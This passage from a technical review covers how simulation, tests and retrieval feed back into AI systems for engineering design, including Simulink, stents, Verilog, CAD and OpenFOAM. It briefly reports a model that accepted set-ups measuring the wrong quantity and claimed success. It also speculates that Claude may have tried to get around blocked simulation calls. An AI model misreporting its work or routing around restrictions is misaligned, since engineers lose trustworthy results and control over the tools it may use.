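In the second condition, the model could still build, inspect and compile Simulink models through the MATLAB tool interface, but the server rejected every simulation call. The third condition removed the interface and left ordinary file and shell tools. The model could still launch MATLAB scripts from the shell, each in a fresh session, and the restrictions as described did not stop those scripts from running simulations. The third condition therefore mainly measures the loss of a convenient interface. Without the interface, the model scored higher than the full system on two tasks, one in battery systems (75.01 against 73.33) and one in fluid systems (85.81 against 79.78), but it scored zero on seven others.

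The drop from 78.46 to 7.88 is too large to be noise, but it overstates how much simulation contributes across the whole benchmark. The full system scores only 42.86 over all 101 tasks, so that score can't fall by 70 points. Zhang and colleagues also reused the full system's scores from the main experiment. If they selected the tasks by those same scores, luck inflated the baseline somewhat, and fresh runs would probably have scored a little lower.

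The missing files are a bigger problem for interpreting the results. In 14 of the 30 runs without simulation, the system delivered no file, although saving a file doesn't require a simulation result. The rejected calls may have interrupted scripts that also built or saved the model, or Claude may have spent its effort looking for a way around the block. In either case, the experiment withheld information and also disrupted the system's usual workflow.

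Even if disruption caused all 14 missing files, the 16 that the system delivered still had an average score of only about 15. Ten of them ran, and four qualified, with an average score of about 59. Most of the loss among the 16 therefore came from models that didn't run, lacked a required function or produced no valid output, rather than from models that worked but performed poorly. This suggests that Claude uses simulation here largely for debugging.

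Claude Code scored only one to three points lower in the software repair experiment when it was forbidden to execute code. The effect could plausibly be larger for Simulink, where behaviour depends on numerical values and on interactions between blocks that are hard to predict by reading. But the ablation covers only one model in one scaffold, on favourable tasks. To isolate the value of the information that simulations provide, an experimenter would have to leave the simulation calls working and change only what they return.

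### Fifteen simulations for a stent

Starostina and colleagues ran a small experiment of that kind in their stent study of November 2026. In the main run, GPT-6 Astra had 15 simulations, including one of the original stent. It lowered the strain score Q by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, while keeping the stent's inner diameter, shortening and metal volume within limits. The model calls cost US$19.44. Rebuilding and remeshing the same design changed Q by at most about 0.003, so the improvement is far larger than the numerical noise.

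The baseline was Tosca, an industrial program that improves a shape by moving the points on its surface in small steps. From the same starting design and with the same number of simulations, Tosca lowered Q by 10% on its third simulation and then stopped improving. It can't change proportions such as the length of the struts' straight legs. Tosca did better when it started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call. That design was 7.5% better than the original, and Tosca raised the total improvement to 20%. Starostina and colleagues used Tosca's standard settings and acknowledge that an expert might get better results with it.

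In the first round of the main run, the model submitted three ideas together, each with a prediction. The rebuilt original had a Q of 0.1599.

| Idea | Predicted Q | Simulated Q |
|---|---|---|
| Longer legs | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Less narrowing at the crown tips | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| Metal moved around on every crown | 0.141 | 0.121 |

The first idea worked but made the stent's inner diameter too small. The model predicted that the second would reduce strain, but in the simulation it increased strain. The third provided three quarters of the final gain, when the model had seen results only for the original stent. Most of the improvement therefore came from general knowledge of mechanics and one detailed simulation. The other 11 simulations added eight percentage points and brought the stent's shortening, which had exceeded the stated limit, well within it. The model's predictions also improved,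 with errors in Q falling from between 0.010 and 0.020 in the first round to at most 0.0035 from the fourth round onward.

The researchers tested whether the model used the numbers it received by replaying the run up to a chosen round and swapping the results between similar crowns. The tables still looked plausible, but the wrong crowns appeared as the most strained. Given shuffled results after the first round, the model made 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. Fourteen were for crowns among the five worst in the false table, and only one was for a crown among the five that were actually worst. Late in the run, when the model was correcting individual crowns, it targeted the truly strained ones when it had the real results but not when it had the shuffled ones.

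Because the workflow stayed intact, this is better evidence than a plain ablation that the content of the feedback matters. It doesn't show how much the content matters, because there were only two continuations per condition and nobody simulated the resulting designs. The crown-by-crown corrections in the last rounds of the original run were also too small to change Q by more than the noise.

The study includes two simpler problems. One is an elastic plate with a hole and up to 26 adjustable values. Four language models had three runs each, with 14 new designs per run, and lowered the peak stress by 27% to 47%. Tosca lowered it by 36% on this problem, which is one of its own bundled examples, and nine of the 12 runs did better. The other problem is a single crown with only four adjustable values and 12 new designs. Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method, lowered the strain by a median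 of 10.2%. Language models that used their full budget lowered it by 10.1% to 22.3%, but only one of the six beat that median in two of its three sessions. The language models' advantage was much less consistent on this problem, where a conventional optimiser could search all the values itself.

### Wrong loads, supports and physics

A solver calculates the answer to the problem it receives, and it usually gives no warning if that is the wrong problem. For example, a simulation of a beam with length L and a force F at its centre runs without an error whether the ends are clamped rigidly or free to rotate. With clamped ends, the largest bending moment is FL/8. If the real bolts let the ends rotate freely, it is FL/4, so the stress is two times higher and the deflection four times higher than the simulation predicts.

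A feedback loop can make such a mistake more dangerous. Suppose the stress limit is 200 MPa and the model has to save weight. It thins the beam until the clamped simulation gives 190 MPa, but the stress in the real beam is then 380 MPa. The original, heavier beam might have been strong enough despite the wrong assumption. More rounds of feedback don't help, because every round uses the same assumption.

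Wrong loads have the same effect, and a mislabeled surface can cause them. In the CAD study by Son and colleagues, the controller reports any of the model's load and support labels that it can't use, but a valid label on the wrong surface could still lead to a normal-looking stress report for the wrong load case. Systems that set up fluid simulations run the same risk with inlets and walls.

The physical model can also leave out something that matters, as the stent simulation does with crimping, which squeezes the stent onto its balloon. When one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs was tested in a more detailed model that includes crimping, it needed about 16% more crimping force than the original, and neighbouring crown tips touched at full crimp. At full expansion, the most damaged spot had 63% less damage, but more of the metal passed the threshold at which the material begins to fail (8.6%,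 against 7.0%). Feedback from the simpler model could not have revealed the increase in crimping force. The detailed model takes 17 to 39 hours per design, compared with two for the simpler one, so the researchers didn't use it in the loop.

For the stent, a person wrote the simulation set-up. Starostina and colleagues also had six language models write their own set-ups for a simple bar whose best design is known. Five of the six produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest model accepted set-ups that ran but measured something other than what was intended, and it reported success.

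An independent estimate can catch some of these errors. Mudur and colleagues had a second model make a rough analytical estimate before the simulation, then compare it with the solver's result. Such an estimate could reveal a deflection that is wrong by a factor of four, unless it also assumes clamped ends, but it would not show that the analysis had left out crimping.

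## Tests that accept or reject a design

A test is code that applies chosen inputs or loads to a design, compares the result with an expected value or a limit, and returns pass or fail. A simulator alone returns only numbers, and someone still has to decide whether they are good enough. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that tests are less thorough than a proof checker. A wrong design can pass if no test covers the fault, and a correct one can fail if the expected value is wrong.

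### Feedback, selection and stopping

A scaffold can use the same tests to show the model what failed, to choose among several candidates, and to decide when to stop. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a software-repair scaffold that does all three. One model call proposes a patch, and the scaffold runs the tests. A separate call then investigates each failing test and writes a report, which is used in the next proposal. The loop ends when every test passes. If it runs out of rounds first, the scaffold submits the patch that passes the most new tests without breaking any old ones.

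A bad test used as feedback may waste a round, but the model can still recover. If the test is used as a stopping rule instead, it determines what the engineer receives.

Results depend heavily on who writes the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 writing the patches, TDFlow solved 94.3% of tasks with human-written tests and 68.0% with tests that Claude 4 Sonnet had written from the bug reports. The human-written tests were the benchmark's own grading tests, which are normally hidden, so the 94.3% measures how often the system can satisfy tests it can see and isn't comparable with ordinary scores on the benchmark.

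Han and colleagues also found that TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks for which every model-written test was valid, meaning that the test failed on the original code and passed on the official fix. Invalid tests therefore probably caused much of the gap, although bugs that a model can reproduce in a valid test may also be easier to fix.

### How far to trust an accepted design

Suppose a share p of a system's candidates is correct. The tests accept a correct candidate with probability b and a wrong one with probability a, which is the false acceptance rate. A share pb of all candidates is then correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and accepted. Among accepted candidates, the correct share is

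pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

Take tests with b = 0.95 and a = 0.10, and 1,000 candidates:

| | p = 0.30 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 285 | 19 |
| Wrong and accepted | 70 | 98 |
| Correct share of accepted designs | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Both columns use the same tests. On the harder task, there are so many wrong candidates that the 10% of them that pass outnumber the correct ones by five to one.

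The formula is easier to read as odds. Before testing, the odds that a candidate is correct are p/(1 − p), and passing the tests multiplies them by b/a, which is 9.5 here. Reducing a therefore usually raises the share of passing candidates that are correct far more than raising b does. At p = 0.02, cutting a from 0.10 to 0.01 raises that share from 0.16 to 0.66, while raising b to 1 raises it only to 0.17.

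The term "false positive rate" causes confusion. In statistics, it means a, the share of wrong designs that pass. The share of passing designs that are wrong is the false discovery rate, and one can rise while the other falls. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, using the original tests as the filter and a much larger test set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. But Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models had a higher false discovery rate on the same benchmark.

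Both findings can be true. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are subtler, so a larger share of its wrong programs pass the tests (a rises). If, for illustration, 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's were correct, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

### Why more attempts don't help with this

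Now let the scaffold draw independent candidates until the tests accept one, up to a limit of N. Each candidate passes with probability s = pb + (1 − p)a, so

P(something passes) = 1 − (1 − s)^N

P(a correct design is accepted) = (pb/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves a more general version of the second formula. Its first factor is the correct share from before, and N does not appear in it. For the hard task with p = 0.02, the probabilities are:

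| Attempts allowed | Nothing passes | Correct design accepted | Wrong design accepted | pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 50 | below 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Within 50 attempts, the system has probably produced a correct design, but it usually accepts a wrong one first. Generating more candidates after the first acceptance and choosing at random among those that pass would not help, because later accepted candidates are no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as continuing and saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

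When tasks differ in difficulty, allowing more attempts makes accepted designs less reliable. Suppose the probability p that an attempt is correct is 0.30 for half the tasks and 0.02 for the other half. With one attempt per task, 64% of accepted designs are correct. This falls to 53% with up to ten attempts and 48% with up to 50, because the later acceptances come mostly from the hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues observed this decline on HumanEval. When they assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation.

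A filter can also lower a system's benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that discarding patches that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1% when the system had only one attempt. The judge had rejected some correct patches, and the system had no others to submit. However, the benchmark counts a missing answer as a failure, while an engineer may well prefer no design to a bad one.

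### When the errors are correlated

A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Requiring both to pass changes a from 0.10 to 0.01 and b from 0.95 to about 0.90, which at p = 0.02 raises the share of accepted designs that are correct from 0.16 to 0.65. If the second test passes everything the first one passed, the share stays at 0.16. If one model wrote both tests from the same description, the share is probably somewhere in between.

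The worst case is a misreading that affects both the design and its tests. If a model mistakes an active-low reset for an active-high one when writing both the circuit and the expected outputs, the circuit passes because of the error. Generating more candidate designs doesn't help if most of them contain the same misreading.

Iyengar measured correlated errors among eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are correct exactly when they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, as they did here. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change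 helped, reducing wrong acceptances by a quarter.

### A Python model as the reference for a circuit

Writing the reference in a language the model knows better can reduce shared mistakes. In *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses a circuit's description to write test inputs and a Python program meant to behave like the circuit. Running the program on those inputs gives the expected outputs. With GPT-4, between 94.0% and 98.6% of the Python programs were correct, depending on the benchmark.

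The model's first test inputs were often poor. For a circuit with four states, A to D, that outputs 1 only in state D, the model proposed the input sequence 1, 1, 0. This takes the circuit from A through B to C, so a circuit that always outputs 0 would pass the test. The scaffold therefore measures line coverage, the share of the Python program's lines that run when given the inputs. If coverage is below 85%, the scaffold gives the model a list of the lines and branches that did not run, and the model writes new inputs. In the example, coverage was 60%, and the model extended the sequence to 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which reaches D.

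A second language model then writes the Verilog. The scaffold compiles it, simulates it on the same inputs and returns any mismatches to the model until the outputs agree. GPT-4's pass@1 on 156 hand-written problems was 77.2% with this procedure and 43.5% without it.

Coverage feedback made accepted circuits much more reliable. Without it, between 22% and 29% of the circuits that passed GPT-4's testbenches were wrong. Adding it reduced that share to below 9% on every benchmark, including a drop from 28.4% to 7.6% on the 50 circuits in RTLLM v2.0. With GPT-3.5, the share fell from about 30% to below 12%. Tan and colleagues call this share the false positive rate, but it is a false discovery rate because they divide by the number of passing designs.

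The 7.6% false discovery rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for harder circuits. If 60% of the candidates had been correct and all of those had passed, that rate would imply that the testbenches accepted about 12% of the incorrect candidates. If only 20% of the candidates were correct, the same testbenches would produce a set of accepted circuits of which a third were wrong.

Line coverage also misses some errors. The extended sequence for the four-state circuit exercises only six of its eight transitions, so a circuit that responds wrongly to a 1 in state D would still pass. Current models presumably write better first tests than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but this limit of line coverage doesn't depend on the model.

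### Property tests for CAD parts

A CAD description rarely fixes every dimension, so comparing a part with a single reference solid can penalise a valid design. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) test the part's properties instead in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*. Each test is a short Python program that queries the solid through CadQuery. For a disk with four holes, the tests might count the separate solids, check that there are five cylindrical faces, and compare the overall proportions with the description. The benchmark has about 5,900 tests for 200 parts, and each part has an abstract and a detailed description.

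To check whether the tests detect errors, Mallis and colleagues generated mutants, which are versions of a correct part with a deliberate fault such as a missing or off-centre hole. For the abstract descriptions, the best model's first tests caught 65% of the mutants, and about one in ten of its working tests also rejected the correct part. The scaffold then showed the model which faults the tests had missed and let it revise them for up to four rounds. On mutants not used in the revision, the detection rate rose from 55% to 73%.

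The study also tested several kinds of feedback that a model can receive while it designs a part. In the last two conditions of the table, the model writes its own tests as well as the part, but the benchmark's tests still determine the score. The results are for abstract descriptions. "Invalid" means that the program crashed, which counts as a failure.

| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.6, invalid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, passes | GPT-5.2, invalid | GPT-5.2, passes |
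|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (written CadQuery guide only) | 13.0% | 64.0% | 18.0% | 60.0% |
| Errors from the geometry kernel | 0% | 71.5% | 0.5% | 69.5% |
| Kernel errors and four rendered views | not tested | not tested | 0.5% | 69.5% |
| Kernel errors and the model's own tests | 0% | 76.5% | 1.5% | 72.0% |
| The same, with printed measurements | 0% | 81.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% |

Connecting the model to the kernel almost eliminated crashes. Tests and printed measurements together added 9.5 points for Claude, and about half of that gain came from the measurements. In one run, a test showed that an attempted union had left two separate solids, and the model moved the parts until they overlapped.

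GPT-5.2 gained at most 2.5 points from tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 4.5 on the detailed descriptions. Claude also wrote the benchmark's grading tests, so the tests it writes while designing may resemble them, which could explain part of its advantage.

The rendered views did not raise GPT-5.2's pass rate. In the CADSmith experiment, where a separate judge saw the images, they greatly reduced the mean surface distance. Avoiding a few badly wrong parts can also lower that mean a lot while hardly changing a pass rate.

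### Choosing among ten circuits

If a system has already produced several circuits, it can use tests to rank them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, compared ways of choosing among ten candidates from each of nine models, on 156 problems from VerilogEval-v2 and 56 from ResBench. Their own method, EAHC, works as follows:

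1. A small language model writes five testbenches from the description, with similar examples to copy from.
2. The scaffold runs all ten candidates and groups those with identical test results.
3. The small model also judges each candidate by reading its code, three times, without seeing the test results.
4. Each group's score is 0.6 times the share of tests passed plus 0.4 times the best judgement in the group. The scaffold picks the candidate with the best judgement from the top group.

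| How the answer is chosen | VerilogEval-v2, nine models | ResBench, nine models | VerilogEval-v2, GPT-5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no choice | 54.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests by the model that wrote the circuits | 54.7% | 58.7% | 78.2% |
| Tests by GPT-5 | 59.2% | 63.3% | 78.2% |
| EAHC (tests and judge) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 71.3% | 77.8% | 92.3% |

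On VerilogEval-v2, tests written by the same model that wrote the circuits barely improved the average. EAHC recovered more than 60% of the possible gain on both benchmarks, but for GPT-5 on VerilogEval-v2, every method of using tests to select a circuit did worse than a single answer. When most candidates are correct, a bad test has more opportunities to demote a good circuit. The single answers were also generated without random sampling, which may account for some of the difference.

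Yang and colleagues found that EAHC's testbenches accepted 12.8% of wrong circuits and rejected 47.3% of correct ones on VerilogEval-v2. With a = 0.128, b = 0.527 and p = 0.30, the acceptance formula gives a correct share of only 0.64 among accepted circuits. A strict filter would also discard almost half of the correct circuits, so EAHC uses the test results as one part of a score.

Combining tests with a judge helps because the two make partly different mistakes, but those mistakes are not independent. When each was used alone, the tests and the judge both chose a wrong circuit in 16.1% of the 533 cases that had both correct and wrong candidates, compared with the 9.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rate was 22.2% for circuits with internal memory and 25.8% for state machines, such as the four-state circuit above. Descriptions of such circuits often omit details such as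 the reset polarity, so the tests and the judge may rely on the same wrong guess, although some of these problems may just be hard for both.

Showing the test results to the judge lowered the average on VerilogEval-v2 from 65.1% to 60.6%. The judge tended to approve whatever had passed and criticise whatever had failed.

### Tests that coding models write for themselves

Models that repair software often write tests even when their scaffold doesn't require it. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all in the same simple scaffold. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files in 97.6%. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of the tests, so the researchers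 also changed the prompts.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 → 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 → 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new test files | 317 → 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new test files | 300 → 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to about six percentage points for Kimi and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

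The content of the test files helps explain the small effect. In solved tasks with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that print a value and only five that check one. Most of these "tests" therefore only display the program's behaviour and could not accept or reject a patch automatically. A model can get the same information from a one-line command, and the revised prompts still allowed it to run the project's existing tests. A newly designed circuit or bracket usually has no existing tests, so the small effect may not carry over to engineering design.

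## Retrieval of documentation and past examples

A failed test shows that a design is wrong, but that doesn't help much if the model has never learned the function name or file format it needs. Retrieval can supply this information. The scaffold searches a collection of documents for passages related to the task and adds them to the prompt. The usual term for this in papers is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

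Much of the engineering evidence comes from OpenFOAM, an open-source package for simulating fluid flow. An OpenFOAM simulation, or case, is a folder of text files that define the mesh, time step, numerical schemes, fluid, turbulence model, starting values and boundary conditions. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical case at six or seven files and 300 to 600 lines. The files have to agree with each other. For example, if one sets the velocity at a boundary that the mesh doesn't have, the solver stops. Most of the systems below search for examples in the library of working tutorial cases that comes with OpenFOAM.

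### From a document to the prompt

*IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026) describes a fairly elaborate retrieval process. The scaffold first splits the documents into chunks, cutting at section headings where it can. It aims for about 400 words per chunk of documentation and repeats 100 words across each cut so that passages near the edge keep their context.

Source code needs to be split differently, because a break in the middle of a function separates its name from its contents. Zhang and Yakobson compared splitting methods on 300 questions about pymatgen, a Python library for materials science. The best method split the code at natural boundaries and added the enclosing class and imports to each chunk. It produced 97.0% correct answers, compared with 94.3% to 96.0% for chunks of fixed length. The difference is three to eight questions, so the choice of method mattered little in this test.

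The next step is to index the chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers (3,072 of them in Kumar's system), and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A keyword index instead scores chunks by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

When a request arrives, the scaffold turns it into a query. Users often choose different words from the documentation: someone might ask about warm air rising in a room when the relevant file only contains the name of a solver. Kumar's scaffold therefore has a language model rewrite the request in three ways, one about the physics, one with OpenFOAM keywords and one about troubleshooting. It searches with all four versions and merges the four ranked lists by giving each chunk the score

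Σ 1 / (60 + rank in the list)

with one term for each list that contains the chunk. A chunk that comes first in one list and is missing from the others scores 1/61, or 0.016. A chunk that comes fifth in all four lists scores 4/65, or 0.062, and therefore ranks higher.

The best chunks may still be near-copies of one another. To avoid wasting space on them, the scaffold picks chunks one at a time and chooses the highest value of

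0.6 × (similarity to the query) − 0.4 × (similarity to the closest chunk already picked)

Suppose one candidate chunk has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and 0.95 to a chunk already picked, while the corresponding similarities for another are 0.70 and 0.40. Their values are 0.10 and 0.26, so the scaffold picks the second, although it matches the query less well. The scaffold then places the chosen chunks, typically five, before the task in the prompt.

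Kumar scored this process mainly by the share of expected terms, such as solver and file names, that appeared in the retrieved text. On 30 test queries, the full process scored 75.6%. It scored 25.9% with a single query instead of four, and 25.5% without a fixed set of expert notes. These scores don't measure whether the resulting simulations were any better.

Better retrieval scores don't always lead to better answers. Zhang and Yakobson also compared embeddings with keyword search on 500 questions about VASP, a program for simulating materials. Embeddings ranked the right passage higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91 against 0.48 for keyword search. This measure is 1 if the right passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Yet the model answered 498 questions correctly with keyword search and 495 with embeddings.

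A system may not need a prepared index. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model searches the tutorial folder with ordinary commands such as `find` and `grep`. This suits OpenFOAM because its solvers and boundary types have fixed names. Any search method is still limited by what the collection contains. One of Kumar's cases, a column of particles in a gas, scored only 27% because the documents barely mentioned the files it needs.

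### Documentation and worked cases

Interface documentation describes the functions or settings a program accepts, but the model still has to choose and combine them. A worked case is a complete set of choices that somebody has already run, so it may contain much of the answer.

Zhang and Yakobson's system, MatClaw, mainly retrieves library source code, which serves as interface documentation. On the pymatgen questions, retrieval raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 83.3% to 96.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 76.3% to 87.7%. If a script made ten pymatgen calls at these accuracy rates and nothing caught a mistake, retrieval would raise GPT-4.1's chance of getting them all right from 0.16 to 0.71.

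That calculation probably overstates the benefit in practice, because running the code also exposes many wrong calls. In two long MatClaw runs, the system used an invalid option name and corrected it without help. The model also couldn't learn from the source code how long to simulate. In its first attempt at training a force model for a crystal, it chose runs of 1 picosecond, although the copper atoms take more than 10 picoseconds to move between their two stable positions. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least 20 picoseconds. They also gave the system a research paper, which it used to derive rules for discarding unphysical data.

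Worked cases can supply requirements that the prompt leaves out. One *CFDLLMBench* prompt asks for a simulation of compressible flow over a forward-facing step. It specifies the solver, inlet velocity, temperature and time step, but not the height of the step or the size of the duct. Somasekharan and colleagues left out the geometry on purpose, expecting systems to retrieve it from the tutorial. Without the tutorial, even an expert in fluid dynamics would have to guess the dimensions.

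### Early results with OpenFOAM

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built one of the first such systems, *MetaOpenFOAM*, on GPT-4o. Separate model calls plan the case, write its files, run it and review any errors, and the scaffold allows up to 20 rounds of correction. On eight tasks with ten runs each, 85% of the runs finished and met all the user's requirements. That share fell to 27.5% without the reviewer and to zero without retrieval.

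Without retrieval, GPT-4o went through an average of 19.2 correction rounds, but the many error messages didn't make up for the missing tutorials. Part of the reason was missing geometry. One task asked for "pitzDaily" flow, named after a tutorial about a channel with a backward-facing step. Without the tutorial, the system wrongly simulated flow in a plain cube, and the simulation ran to completion.

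Even a poorly matched example could help. For flow in a square cavity with a moving lid, the closest case the search found was a sloshing cylinder. The system passed 60% of its runs on this task with retrieval and none without it. An unrelated case can at least show which files OpenFOAM expects and how to write them.

Foam-Agent, a later system, divides the tutorials among several indices (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025). It first classifies the request and looks for a case with a similar folder structure, then searches a separate index for the detailed settings. Other indices hold run scripts and command documentation. Each search returns ten candidates, and Foam-Agent discards those that are too dissimilar or use the wrong solver.

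*Foam-Agent 2.0* (2025), by the same group, compares this hierarchical search with a single index on 110 cases, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures are the shares of cases that ran, whether or not their results were correct.

| Retrieval method | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Single index | 44.6% | 84.6% |
| Hierarchical | 57.3% | 88.2% |

The better search added 12.7 points without the reviewer but only 3.6 points, or four cases, with it. Writing the files in order of their dependencies also helped less with the reviewer. It raised execution from 48.2% to 56.4% without the reviewer and from 86.4% to 88.2% with it. Both methods seem to prevent mistakes that the reviewer would mostly have repaired.

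### Cases that run and cases that are right

*CFDLLMBench* uses the same 110 cases, under the name FoamBench Basic, and also checks the results. A case succeeds if it runs and its normalised mean squared error is at most 10%. This error is

Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

where y is the reference solution and ŷ is the system's. The limit is looser than it sounds. Because the errors are squared, 10% corresponds to a typical error of about 32% of the typical size of the field (the square root of 0.10).

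These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Foam-Agent. The first row is for a plain prompt to the model, without the rest of the scaffold.

| Configuration | Runs | Runs and is accurate | Accurate share of running cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither retrieval nor reviewer | 6.4% | 4.5% | 71% |
| Retrieval only | 37.3% | 20.0% | 54% |
| Reviewer only | 47.3% | 24.5% | 52% |
| Both | 83.6% | 33.6% | 40% |

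Adding the reviewer to retrieval made 51 more cases run, but only 15 more gave accurate results. With both components, half of all cases ran but gave wrong results. The reviewer loop reacts to error messages and ends when the solver finishes, so a wrong boundary value or a distorted mesh can go uncorrected.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether retrieval and repair can replace each other. Retrieval raised execution by 31 points without the reviewer and 36 with it, so the two hardly overlapped on that measure. It raised accuracy by 15.5 points without the reviewer and 9.1 with it, which suggests some overlap. The gains without the reviewer are somewhat inflated, because the plain prompt also lacked Foam-Agent's planning steps.

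With the reviewer in place, retrieval raised the scaffold's average cost per case from $1.28 to $6.56 at May 2025 prices, mostly by making prompts longer.

### When repair can replace retrieval

Error messages sometimes contain the documentation that a model lacks. In one run by Xiao and colleagues, the model described a gas with the mixture type `perfectGas`, which doesn't exist in that version of OpenFOAM. OpenFOAM rejected the name, and the log listed `pureMixture` as the supported option. The model switched to `pureMixture` and got past the error. A tutorial would have prevented the mistake, but the model needed only one failed run to correct it.

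This only works if the model knows enough to write something close to a valid case. The accuracy rates of four models in Foam-Agent, again on FoamBench Basic, differ sharply in this respect:

| Model | Neither | Reviewer only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 33.6% |
| o3-mini | 0.9% | 0.9% | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 25.5% | 28.2% |
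| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

The reviewer did not help o3-mini or GPT-4o without retrieval, and helped them only a little with it. It helped Claude 3.5 Haiku only when the model also had the tutorials, in which case it doubled the model's score. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well with either retrieval or the reviewer alone.

The same benchmark shows that the MetaOpenFOAM study's result of zero without retrieval depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, MetaOpenFOAM again produced no accurate cases without retrieval, but 9.1% of its cases were accurate with it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 14.5% were accurate without retrieval and 13.6% with it, even though retrieval raised the share of cases that ran from 40.0% to 55.5%.

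An ablation therefore measures the value of retrieval for one model and one set of other components. The result also depends on the order in which components are removed. *EasyFoam* (2026), which describes a newer OpenFOAM system, specifies four variants for its ablation on 63 tasks. Only the last variant removes the system's written domain guidance, after an earlier one has removed repair. The comparison can show how much the guidance helps a system that can't repair its cases, which may be much more than it helps the full system.

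### Test cases with a parent in the collection

The 110 FoamBench Basic cases come from only 11 OpenFOAM tutorials. Somasekharan and colleagues made ten variations of each tutorial by changing values such as inlet velocity, viscosity or wall temperature. Foam-Agent's collection consists of OpenFOAM tutorials, so the tutorial behind each test case is presumably in it. All eight MetaOpenFOAM tasks are also modified tutorials, and Kumar's collection includes the tutorials behind the test cases.

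This makes the benchmark mostly a test of finding the right tutorial and changing a few numbers. That skill is useful, since engineers often start from an old case. But the results are weak evidence of how a system would perform on a flow for which nobody has written a similar case.

The 110 cases also provide less evidence than 110 independent cases would, because if a search method fails to find one parent tutorial, all ten of its variations may fail together. The gain of 12.7 points from hierarchical search is 14 cases, which could in principle come from two tutorials. A better test would remove the parent tutorial from the collection before running each case. The cavity task, for which the search retrieved a sloshing cylinder, is an accidental example of such a test. Retrieval still helped there, but it is a single task with an old model.

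Somasekharan and colleagues also wrote FoamBench Advanced, a set of 16 harder cases that they describe as unlike the tutorials. Xiao and colleagues classified nine of these cases as close variants of existing tutorials. The other seven require a new mesh around an obstacle. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that its system ran all 16 cases with access to a local tutorial folder, compared with a previous best of 62.5%. Nine of those 16 successes could therefore depend on a closely matching tutorial.

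Withholding the tutorials doesn't remove them from the model's training data. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code produced accurate results on 80.9% of FoamBench Basic without retrieved tutorials. Some of the prompts omit the geometry, so the model probably remembered it from the tutorials, unless it found the copy of them that normally comes with OpenFOAM.

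### What stronger models still gain

Shi and Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks in mid-2026. The model had no tutorials in one condition, could open any from a list in another, and had to read the relevant one before starting in the third. In all three conditions, it could run its work and correct errors.

| Benchmark | No tutorials | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench Basic (110 cases) | 80.9% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
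| SimBench (45 cases) | 48.9% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
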